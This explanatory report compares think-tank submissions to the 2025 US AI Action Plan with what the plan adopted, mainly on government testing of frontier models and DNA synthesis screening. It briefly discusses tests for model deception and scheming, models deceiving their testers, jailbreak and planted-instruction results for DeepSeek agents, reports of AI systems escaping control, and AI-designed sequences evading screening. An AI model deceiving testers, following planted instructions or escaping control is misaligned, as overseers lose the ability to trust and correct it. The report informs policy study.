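# Think-tank submissions to the 2025 America's AI Action Plan: which recommendations were adopted and which were dropped

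## The request for comments, the think tanks and the plan

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, set out the second Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence. Earlier that year the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public what the plan should contain, and it later posted more than ten thousand replies. Some came from think tanks, the policy research organizations concentrated around Washington. Several of these wanted the government to test the most capable AI models, screen orders for custom-made DNA, and stop advanced chips from reaching China. Others mainly wanted little government interference. The submissions and the plan are both public, so anyone can compare them to see which requests were adopted.

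### The order and the request

The plan began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's main order on AI. The new order required the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to write an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). The plan had to serve the order's policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

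The same three officials also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. This second task mattered to the think tanks because the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tested AI models inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the federal rules on screening DNA orders both dated from the Biden years. The safety-minded groups therefore spent a fair part of their submissions defending programs and rules that already existed.

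The request for information (RFI), a formal government call for public comment, followed on 6 February. The *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which the National Science Foundation issued on OSTP's behalf, invited responses from anyone until 11:59 p.m. on 15 March. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages. The notice listed about twenty possible subjects, from chips and energy to procurement and export controls, and encouraged concrete proposals. It also made the administration's leanings clear by stating that one purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

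Every submitter had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the submission's contents in the plan "without attribution". The drafters could therefore copy whole paragraphs without credit, so the lack of a credit is not evidence of where an idea came from.

OSTP released the comments on 24 April, according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). In its announcement, the White House (2025) described a seven-week comment period, but the dates in the request allow a little over five weeks. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, collected the responses. Its official page, *Comments Received in Response to*, holds the 10,068 that remained after it removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request.

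The White House published the plan one day after the 180-day deadline. Trump signed three accompanying executive orders: one against "woke AI" in the federal government, one to speed up permits for data centers, and one to promote exports of American AI technology. The plan and the orders differ in legal effect.

### Who answered

The most detailed count of the replies comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that also submitted one. IFP used AI to extract the recommendations from all the published comments and launched a searchable database of them on 29 April 2025. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, about 93%. About 40% of these were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. More than 90% were very short, hostile in tone and without a policy proposal, and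 nearly all concerned copyright.

IFP then singled out 721 submissions from organizations as the ones most likely to hold substantive ideas, and drew 4,784 recommendations from them, between six and seven apiece. (Taking the individuals away from the total leaves 755, not 721. IFP did not explain the difference.) It sorted the recommendations into 20 topics, of which the most popular were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. It gave counts only for the popular topics close to its own interests:

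| Topic | Recommendations | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits, federal land for data centers, more transmission lines |
| Security | 721 | Protection of model weights, security standards for AI developers |
| Talent and education | 662 | Immigration reform, retraining, AI lessons in schools |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | Standard risk tests, incident reporting, research on how models work |
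| Government procurement | 476 | Quicker security approval, commercial contract terms |
| Basic science | 462 | Federal research money, computing power for academics |
| Export controls | 194 | More staff for enforcement, new chip rules, easier licenses for allies |
| Open-source AI | 156 | Funding and computing power for open models, responsible release practices |

Think tanks tended to focus on security and export controls. Frontier AI companies concentrated instead on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided civil rights, ethics and evidence of risks. Industry associations took positions closest to those of the companies, academics asked for basic science and computing facilities, and advocacy groups wrote about civil rights, data and intellectual property. About 12% of recommendations called for action by the Commerce Department, more than for any other government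 body. The department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of AISI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls.

IFP gave no error rate, so readers cannot tell how often the software missed a recommendation, misread one or split one request into several. The counts also depend on what is treated as a single recommendation. For example, one bullet point in a submission asked for both a study of chip-tracking technology and a registry of exported chips, which could reasonably count as one recommendation or two. A recommendation could have several topic labels, so the figures in the table overlap and are not shares of a single total.

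The clusters are the larger problem for anyone comparing submissions with the plan. IFP summarizes the requests on incident reporting as "requiring/allowing" AI developers to disclose security breaches, which combines two different requests. Often the entire dispute is whether companies must report or merely may. The database is a good guide to which topics organizations wrote about and in roughly what proportion, but finding out what a think tank asked for requires reading its submission.

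### The think tanks

Eight think tanks come up repeatedly, and they fall into rough pairs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) focus on building. IFP describes itself as a nonpartisan think tank for innovation policy. Its submission (Institute for Progress, 2025) covers six areas: data centers and their power supply, open-source AI, ambitious government research projects, testing of models for national security, foreign talent, and export controls. Much of the submission rests on the argument that AI companies are racing each other, so a company that spends heavily on protection against Chinese state hackers falls behind those that do not. IFP wanted the government to offer companies fast permits and help with finance, and to require strong security in return.

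The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a nonprofit that also favors more construction but expects more dramatic change. Hammond's earlier comment to the government, *Developing a National AI Strategy*, describes FAI as an organization for "a better, freer, and more abundant future". FAI's 2025 submission, *Developing an AI Action Plan*, is unusual in supporting both deregulation of nearly the whole physical economy and closer federal monitoring of the leading AI developers. It argues that both are needed because machines able to replace most office work might arrive as early as 2026. It recommends environmental exemptions for data centers, stricter enforcement against chip smuggling, and a revised version of the Biden-era requirement that developers give the government information about their most powerful models.

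The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) started from the risks of AI. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from IAPS, a nonpartisan research nonprofit, had three goals: trust in American AI, denying foreign adversaries advanced computing, and an ability to react as AI changes. It tried to accommodate the administration's cost-cutting by asking for specialized expertise "rather than headcount". ARI, more willing to use the word regulation, proposed a mix of executive action, White House convening and "carefully targeted regulation" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). It warned that within a few years frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or synthesize deadly pathogens. Its first remedies were a stronger AI Safety Institute,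 safeguards against weapons of mass destruction as a condition of government contracts, and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

Two groups wrote as specialists in biological weapons and pandemics. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an academic center, has worked in the field for 25 years. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025), in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, accepted the administration's premise that regulation should not try to remove every risk, and addressed only high-consequence biological misuse. They asked for government methods to test models for biological dangers, investment in data and computing, preservation of the DNA screening rules, and training for people who work on both AI and biology. NTI | bio, the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sent a much shorter comment with overlapping aims. Carter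 and Teran, in *Public Comment*, put DNA screening first and AISI second, then asked for research on safeguards for models trained on biological data and for American leadership abroad on all of these issues.

An administration hostile to regulation might be expected to follow the free-market think tanks most closely, so their submissions serve as a check on the rest. The R Street Institute, whose stated mission is to promote free markets and limited, effective government, asked the White House to help Congress override the growing patchwork of state AI laws, or at least to consider a "learning period moratorium" on new ones. It also warned against overreach on export controls, which put it at odds with IAPS and FAI. R Street's cybersecurity team filed a separate comment (R Street Institute, 2025), although the request had asked each institution for only one.

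*Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information* (Mittelsteadt, 2025) is a four-page submission from the libertarian Cato Institute. Cato summarizes it in two points. First, government efforts to combat ideological bias in AI could stifle experimentation, so the administration should drop them and instead oppose bias imposed by governments. Second, new tariffs would raise the industry's costs, so the administration should rethink them. Both points went against policies the president was personally attached to.

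The record contains little about who funds this work. Submitters had to give a name and include the reuse statement, but were not asked about their funders. IAPS wrote that it accepts no money that could compromise the integrity of its research, but it did not name a donor in its description of itself.

These eight were a small share of the respondents. Just Security lists others, including the Center for a New American Security, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for Democracy & Technology and MITRE, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

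### What kind of document the plan is

The plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Each pillar is divided into short chapters, which give a paragraph or two of reasoning followed by a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions". Good Morning America (2025) reported the commonly cited figure of more than 90 federal actions, while American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* counted 103.

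A submitter would look for the plan's bullet points. Many open by naming the agency in charge, as shown in the unofficial copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) appear often. The Commerce Department had renamed AISI as CAISI in June 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out. Other actions don't name an agency in charge, including a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden.

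The plan sets few timetables. One of them is for agencies and researchers to meet at least twice a year to share what they have learned about testing AI. The plan also provides no new money, so a think tank that asked for a budget could at best see the work assigned without one. It includes calls to "invest" in several fields but gives no amounts, and for retraining workers it directs agencies to use "available discretionary funding" and their existing powers.

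The plan's verbs vary widely in strength, so the presence of a proposal's topic in the plan doesn't show how firmly the proposal was adopted. All federal agencies are to "mandate" access to AI language models, as far as practicable, for employees who could use them. Officials are to "explore" a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal land, and NIST is to "consider" turning a project on detecting deepfakes into a formal guideline.

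None of these verbs binds anyone by itself. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the plan as an advisory document with no force of law and no direct authority over government action. The three executive orders that came with it do bind federal agencies, within the limits of presidential power. The plan's other actions take effect when an agency uses its existing authority or Congress passes a law. American Action Forum concluded that the plan's steps to protect innovation would be unenforceable until Congress acted.

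Even so, Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that most of the recommendations had progressed, though much of the activity was administrative and delivery in energy, infrastructure, procurement and exports was still under way. For think tanks, getting a recommendation into the plan has not always led the government to act on it, and action has sometimes come more than a year later.

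### Four outcomes, and what a match can prove

A proposal from a submission could meet one of four fates.

- *Adopted*: the plan contains an instruction to an agency to do substantially what the submission asked.
- *Weakened*: the idea is in the plan, but in a narrower, voluntary or merely exploratory form.
- *Dropped*: the plan has no mention of the proposal.
- *Contradicted*: the plan, or the administration's conduct around it, is the opposite of what the submission asked.

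FAI wanted the Energy Department to build automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments around the clock, at an estimated cost of $20–40 million. Under the plan, the Energy Department and several other agencies are to "invest in automated cloud-enabled labs for a range of scientific fields". The proposal counts as adopted, even without the money, because the agency FAI named has been instructed to do what FAI wanted. It would have counted as weakened if the sentence had begun with "explore investing", as dropped if the plan had left out laboratories, and as contradicted if the plan had included an instruction to stop funding them.

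The plan contradicts Cato's request on ideological bias. It directs the government to change its procurement rules so that it buys language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", and one of the three executive orders covers the same subject.

Labels of this kind show that two texts agree, but not that the first caused the second. OSTP officials wrote that agencies should weigh a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funds. This was close to what R Street had wanted, since both aimed to discourage state regulation. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the passage also agrees with comments from several large companies and closely mirrors a moratorium on state AI laws that had recently failed in Congress. Any or none of these could be the source of the passage.

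Submitters also duplicated one another's proposals. IFP and FAI both proposed "Special Compute Zones", with a threshold of five gigawatts, where developers could build enormous data centers quickly. The plan has an action to open federal land to data centers but doesn't use the name, and its wording gives no basis for dividing the credit between the two. Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence of influence. ARI arranged its comment under headings taken from the January executive order, and IAPS and the Johns Hopkins center quoted the order's statement of policy. The plan was written from the same order, so it was bound to share a good deal of language with these comments.

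A proposal's absence from the plan also does not prove that the drafters rejected it. IAPP pointed out that the plan does not include legislative priorities, so a proposal that needed a new statute could be missing for that reason.

*Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published the day after the plan, goes through the chapters and picks out one FAI proposal after another. It describes some parts of the plan as "in line with" FAI's submission and uses "parallel" or "echo" for others. FAI did not claim to have put them there, though it had every reason to boast. Better evidence of influence would be an unusual idea that only one submitter had proposed, or an account from somebody who was present when OSTP wrote the text.

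## Government testing of frontier models

Five of the eight think tanks asked the government to test frontier models for dangers to national security. Their proposals differed on who should run the tests, who should see the results, and whether the tests should cover more than weapons and hacking. The plan includes a good part of what they wanted. But the Commerce Department had announced much of that part seven weeks earlier, when it turned AISI into CAISI, so the plan's text is poor evidence of whether the submissions had any influence.

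### What the tests measure

A national security evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, or how an American model compares with a rival country's. Testers give the model tasks from a dangerous field and score the results. In cybersecurity they can do this fairly directly, by giving the model a program with a known flaw and seeing whether it breaks in. Biology and chemistry are harder to test because the real tasks are too dangerous to try. Testers in those fields set exam-style questions about laboratory work, or they measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmless substitute task with the model's help than with a search engine or a textbook. They make this comparison because a model that only repeats the textbook gives an attacker very little extra help.

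The companies run such tests on their own models, and by early 2025 some of the results worried them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cited two examples in its submission. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter safeguards it reserves for models that raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

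Government testers can do some things that companies can't. The correct answer to a question about nuclear weapon design may be secret, so a company can't write the question properly or grade the response. A government team can also compare several companies' unreleased models with what intelligence agencies know about foreign ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that existing government offices were poorly equipped for this work because leading developers knew much more about their technology than anyone outside.

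### AISI in early 2025

AISI was the obvious agency to do the testing, but in March 2025 nobody outside the government could be sure it would last the year. The Biden administration had set it up inside NIST in 2023 without its own statute, so the Commerce Department could close it about as easily as it had opened it, and the review that Trump ordered in January covered its work. AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. The same month, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and reporters learned that NIST was preparing to dismiss several hundred recent hires.

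IAPS asked for a "US AI Center of Excellence" within NIST, which the government could create by "restructuring, re-housing, or replacing" AISI. It did not defend the institute's name, but it wanted a single body to keep the functions. IFP defended AISI as the natural home for the work and praised its technical team, NIST's flexible hiring and high pay, and the trust that industry placed in it, but objected to the mission. NIST exists to improve measurement and standards, and IFP expected that without a strong signal from the White House, AISI would drift toward writing guidelines like NIST's voluntary Risk Management Framework.

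### What the think tanks proposed

IFP wanted the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council to give AISI a national security mission. AISI would work out what American and adversary models could do, using technical information such as unreleased model weights and the specifications of foreign chips. From this it would predict the consequences for national security and write reports, regularly and on demand, for the officials who make security decisions. It would also advise on policy, such as where to set the technical limits in export controls.

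The IAPS version was larger and divided the work among more agencies. Its center at NIST would coordinate, while specialist agencies wrote the secret tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) would cover cyberattack and defense, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, would cover nuclear and radiological dangers. The center would handle chemical and biological tests with the health and homeland security departments. Where appropriate, the testing agencies would sign agreements with developers to get early access to models and give feedback. IAPS also wanted the White House to name one point of contact for developers willing to have their models tested, so that they did not have to navigate a "maze" of agencies.

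Two other IAPS requests went beyond what AISI was mostly known for. The first was to extend the government's evaluation standards to deception and scheming by models, groups of AI agents that might collude, and models' ability to automate AI research. The second was for NIST or another agency to write guidance that helped companies open their models to independent testers, with rules of engagement that shielded good-faith researchers from liability. Companies would offer this protection through their own programs, and IAPS did not ask Congress for a new legal defense.

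ARI and NTI | bio simply wanted a stronger or more senior AISI, and the Johns Hopkins center kept to biological risk.

Neither IFP nor IAPS asked for a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing. IAPS referred to "voluntary testing" and agreements, and IFP assumed that developers would supply the information. The Foundation for American Innovation came closer with its revised reporting requirement, but reporting on a model doesn't require a company to let anyone test it.

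### What the plan contains

The plan names CAISI in 17 action items, one of which appears word for word in both the model-risk and biosecurity chapters. The most important are in the third pillar. There CAISI is to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", helped by agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It is also to check adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behavior, and compare them with American systems. Several agencies, including CAISI, are to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

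A chapter in the first pillar covers evaluation more generally. NIST is to publish guidelines that agencies can use to test AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. CAISI is to host twice-yearly meetings of agencies and researchers. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation are to invest in testbeds where researchers can test AI systems in secure, real-world settings such as farming and health care. These provisions are close to the IAPS requests on measurement and guidance, although the emphasis is on getting AI into use.

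| Request | Made by | In the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security mission for the institute | Institute for Progress | CAISI leads tests for cyber and weapons risks | Adopted |
| Study of both American and adversary models | Institute for Progress | CAISI assesses the capabilities of both | Adopted |
| Reports to security decision-makers | Institute for Progress | No reporting line for test results | Dropped |
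| Advice on the technical limits in export controls | Institute for Progress | No role for CAISI in the export control chapters | Dropped |
| One center at NIST for testing and guidance | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | CAISI leads, other agencies help | Adopted |
| Classified tests by named specialist agencies | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Collaboration with unnamed agencies, no mention of secrecy | Weakened |
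| Early access by agreement | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Partnership with developers, no mention of timing | Weakened |
| Guidance and protection for outside testers | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | A hackathon for academics, nothing on liability | Dropped |
| Tests for deception and automated AI research | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Nothing | Dropped |
| Ties with other countries' AI institutes | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Nothing | Dropped |
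| A stronger or more senior AISI | ARI and NTI's biosecurity program | More tasks and priority in recruitment, no money or change of rank | Weakened |

Some of these labels are debatable, including the one for reporting. The plan puts CAISI in a group with the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, so CAISI might tell officials what an unreleased Chinese model could do. The plan has no similar arrangement for American models, although IFP had both foreign and American models in mind.

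The hackathon is the closest thing to outside testing. Several agencies are to invite "the best and brightest" from American universities to test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. The hackathon gives no added protection to researchers who find dangerous flaws in commercial models after it ends.

The plan's testing chapters do not address the possibility that an American model might deceive its American testers. The plan does mention "malicious behavior," but the phrase refers to what an adversary might have built into its own systems. The research chapter acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, but the remedy it proposes is research on interpretability and control.

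The plan's "AI Centers of Excellence" have a similar name to a proposal in the IAPS submission but a different purpose. The plan's centers are places around the country where companies and researchers can deploy new AI tools quickly under friendly regulators. IAPS proposed a national testing body, whose counterpart in the plan is CAISI.

The plan says little about publishing test results. It calls for CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", only its evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The items on testing American models for cyber and weapons risks contain no instruction to publish anything.

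### The renaming came first

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI on 3 June 2025. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the institute stayed at NIST and received a written mandate. That mandate is still on the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, almost unchanged except that "SI" replaces "AI". The center took its longer name in the autumn of 2026, after Trump told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported.

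Under its June mandate, CAISI is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition. The plan lists those three assessments in nearly the same words and the same order, so that passage almost certainly draws on the mandate.

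All three requests marked as adopted in the table were therefore already government policy when the plan came out. The think tanks may still have had influence, since the government had held their submissions for eleven weeks when Lutnick acted. If they did persuade anyone, it was probably at the Commerce Department in the spring, and the plan later confirmed the resulting policy. But the policy is at least as likely to have come from AISI's own staff, who had strong reason to propose a national security mission as a way to survive.

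CAISI's mandate may also explain some of the omissions. CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which made deception by models and automated AI research easy to leave out in 2025. Its own evaluations are to be unclassified, so the classified tests that IAPS wanted had to come from somewhere else.

CAISI's mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which seems at odds with the international cooperation that IAPS wanted. The United States nevertheless remained in a network with the foreign institutes, which dropped "safety" from its own name. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the United States as a member. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed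 its first guidance on good evaluation practice.

### What CAISI has done since

CAISI carried out the plan's instruction on Chinese models within ten weeks. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had alarmed Washington that January. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. When tested with a common jailbreak, a trick to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert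 them from their tasks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese government narratives as the American models.

Those figures are useful to a developer choosing a model but less informative about the danger that most worried the think tanks, because even a model that refuses nothing can do only as much harm as its capabilities allow. A later assessment covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

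The government tests American models under agreements with their developers. AISI signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated these partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. In practice, they provide the early access that IAPS had recommended and the plan had left vague.

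Testing American models for danger may not have been CAISI's main work. In March 2026, its chief of staff presented slides listing five focus areas (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment for it, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Weapons risks presumably fall under secure deployment.

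In the summer of 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on the Journal's report, described a dispute inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the reported halt. In the letter, published by his office (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked them to allow publication where possible. His reasons were as much commercial as protective, and he argued that more research from CAISI's experts would help American companies that build models and benchmarks.

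CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The halt seems to apply to findings about particular models, since other work has continued to appear:

- In October 2026 the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks for government agencies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first to come out of Scale's partnership with the center.
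- In November the center put out a draft on measuring uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, and has also issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing.
- NIST, the parent agency, launched a separate platform in July that grades models in selected areas on data available nowhere else, as reported by Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

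Outsiders can learn a good deal about how the government thinks models should be tested, but very little about how any American model performed in those tests.

The center has also been short of money and leaders, although the plan made recruiting leading AI researchers a priority. ABC News put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and other staff left too. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

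The reporting line that IFP recommended has returned in a different form. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. IFP made a similar argument in 2025, when it said AISI needed a signal from the White House, but it wanted the reports to go to security officials regularly and under a formal mission. Because the current arrangement is informal and publication has stopped, outsiders can't check whether findings are passed on intact.

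### The order of June 2026

The executive order behind the halt moved part of the testing away from CAISI. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. NIST's director has a consulting role in designing the process but is not one of the officials the NSA must consult about that decision. The order does not name CAISI.

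This is much closer to the division of labor that IAPS proposed than anything in the plan, because the NSA is now responsible for the classified cyber tests. However, IAPS wanted a center at NIST to lead the whole effort. A May draft had left Commerce out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

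The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework for access. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, let the government use it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reported that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer two days and still meet the terms. The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was weak at hacking but dangerous in biology would fall outside the order, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to see it early.

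The plan did not address whether developers must submit their models, but the order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

### Doubts about voluntary access

Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) called the order's promises "performative reassurances" that would change little about how and when companies deploy models. Under the order, a developer decides whether to ask if its model is covered, whether to hand it over, and for how long. The order does not prevent the developer from releasing a model that does badly in the tests.

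*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI has agreements to test models before release, but this makes little difference to anyone outside the government as long as CAISI's results stay private. The group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for leaving people to accept consequential AI systems on faith in institutions rather than on evidence they can verify.

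Secrecy has made these doubts harder to answer. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records. It then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Withholding the hacking tests is reasonable, since publishing a list of them would help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to train their models to pass, but this is a much weaker reason to withhold the rules on who gives access to what.

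The administration replies that mandatory testing would slow American companies down. Trump said he called off a signing ceremony in May because the earlier draft might have become a "blocker" to innovation, and the final order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry. There is also a practical case for voluntary access, since companies tend to show more to testers they trust, and IFP had counted industry's trust among NIST's main assets. Five large developers have signed agreements without being legally required to, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

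Signatures are evidence only that companies will cooperate while testing is a small burden. Cooperation is harder when a government tester wants another month with a finished model and a rival is about to release one. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported.

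## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

The plan lets AI developers decide whether to cooperate with government testers, but the first action item in its biosecurity chapter opens with the word "Require". That item covers nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which suppliers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. Three specialist groups had asked the government to keep or strengthen its screening rules, and the plan included most of what they wanted. They had much less success with their proposals on AI models trained on biological data. The plan itself contributed little to their success on screening, because an executive order had dealt with most of the subject eleven weeks earlier.

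### How a supplier screens an order

Biologists often order DNA online. They send a supplier the sequence they want and the supplier builds the molecule. A laboratory can then join several pieces into a gene, or even into the whole genome of a virus. In April 2024 OSTP issued the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, under which laboratories with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that checked their orders. The check had four steps:

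1. The supplier runs the sequence through software that examines each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. A stretch counts as a "sequence of concern" if its best match is a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes one exception, for stretches identical to something found in an unregulated organism.
2. If the software flags the order, the supplier checks that the customer is legitimate. Federal guidance, summarized in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends checking every recipient of the material, including the person who will finally use it. Buyers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, go through the same check.
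3. The supplier reports orders that look illegitimate.
4. The supplier and the customer keep records of who received any sequence of concern.

Dangerous organisms also carry harmless genes, so a match to a listed pathogen doesn't prove that a sequence is dangerous. Suppliers could exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk, according to compliance advice from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). They could also choose their own screening software. The government mostly relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. To show that it followed the framework, a supplier only had to post a statement on a public website, or give one to the customer and the funding agency on request, as the DNA supplier Biosynthesis explains to its customers.

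The lists of regulated organisms were also a weak point. In its 2023 guidance, the health department warned that genes from unregulated organisms could cause harm when someone puts them into a new genetic setting, so it wanted suppliers to check for more than the lists covered (Federal Register, 2023).

### Why AI raises the stakes

An AI model can help design a pathogen or explain how to make one, but somebody still has to obtain the physical material. In NTI | bio's submission, Carter and Teran called DNA synthesis a key bottleneck between digital designs and biological reality. A supplier's screening of orders doesn't depend on which model the customer used, so it still offers some protection when a developer's safeguards fail or when someone has removed them from a downloaded model.

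AI can also make screening easier to evade. Protein design software can rewrite a toxin's sequence in ways that may leave the protein working. Screening software that searches for resemblance to known threats could then miss it.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs on short fragments of the sequences for disguised proteins of this kind. Two reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. All four had recently been patched against AI-made disguises, so the results may not apply to suppliers running older software. Horvitz still called for different screening methods, because design tools keep improving.

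### What the biosecurity groups asked for

In March 2025 it was unclear whether the framework still applied. Trump had revoked the Biden order that told agencies to write it into their grant terms, but agencies had reportedly already done that, and laboratories had until 26 April to comply. The Johns Hopkins center runs a website that helps suppliers and customers follow the framework, and the center and its colleagues wrote that they were getting many questions about whether the framework was still in effect. They expected that the uncertainty had slowed sign-ups by suppliers.

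They asked the administration to reaffirm the framework, postpone the deadline by a couple of months, and find out what guidance people needed. They especially wanted to keep the stricter rules due in 2026 for benchtop machines and shorter sequences, which agencies might otherwise leave out of their grant terms.

Think tanks that supported screening argued for it partly on commercial grounds. They said that American synthesis companies that screen are market leaders and that almost all the firms that sell screening services are American, so federal purchasing rules would help both groups. This is a sensible argument to make to an administration that dislikes regulation, but the evidence for it is thin. Large companies can better afford to screen, so screening may be a result of their success rather than a cause.

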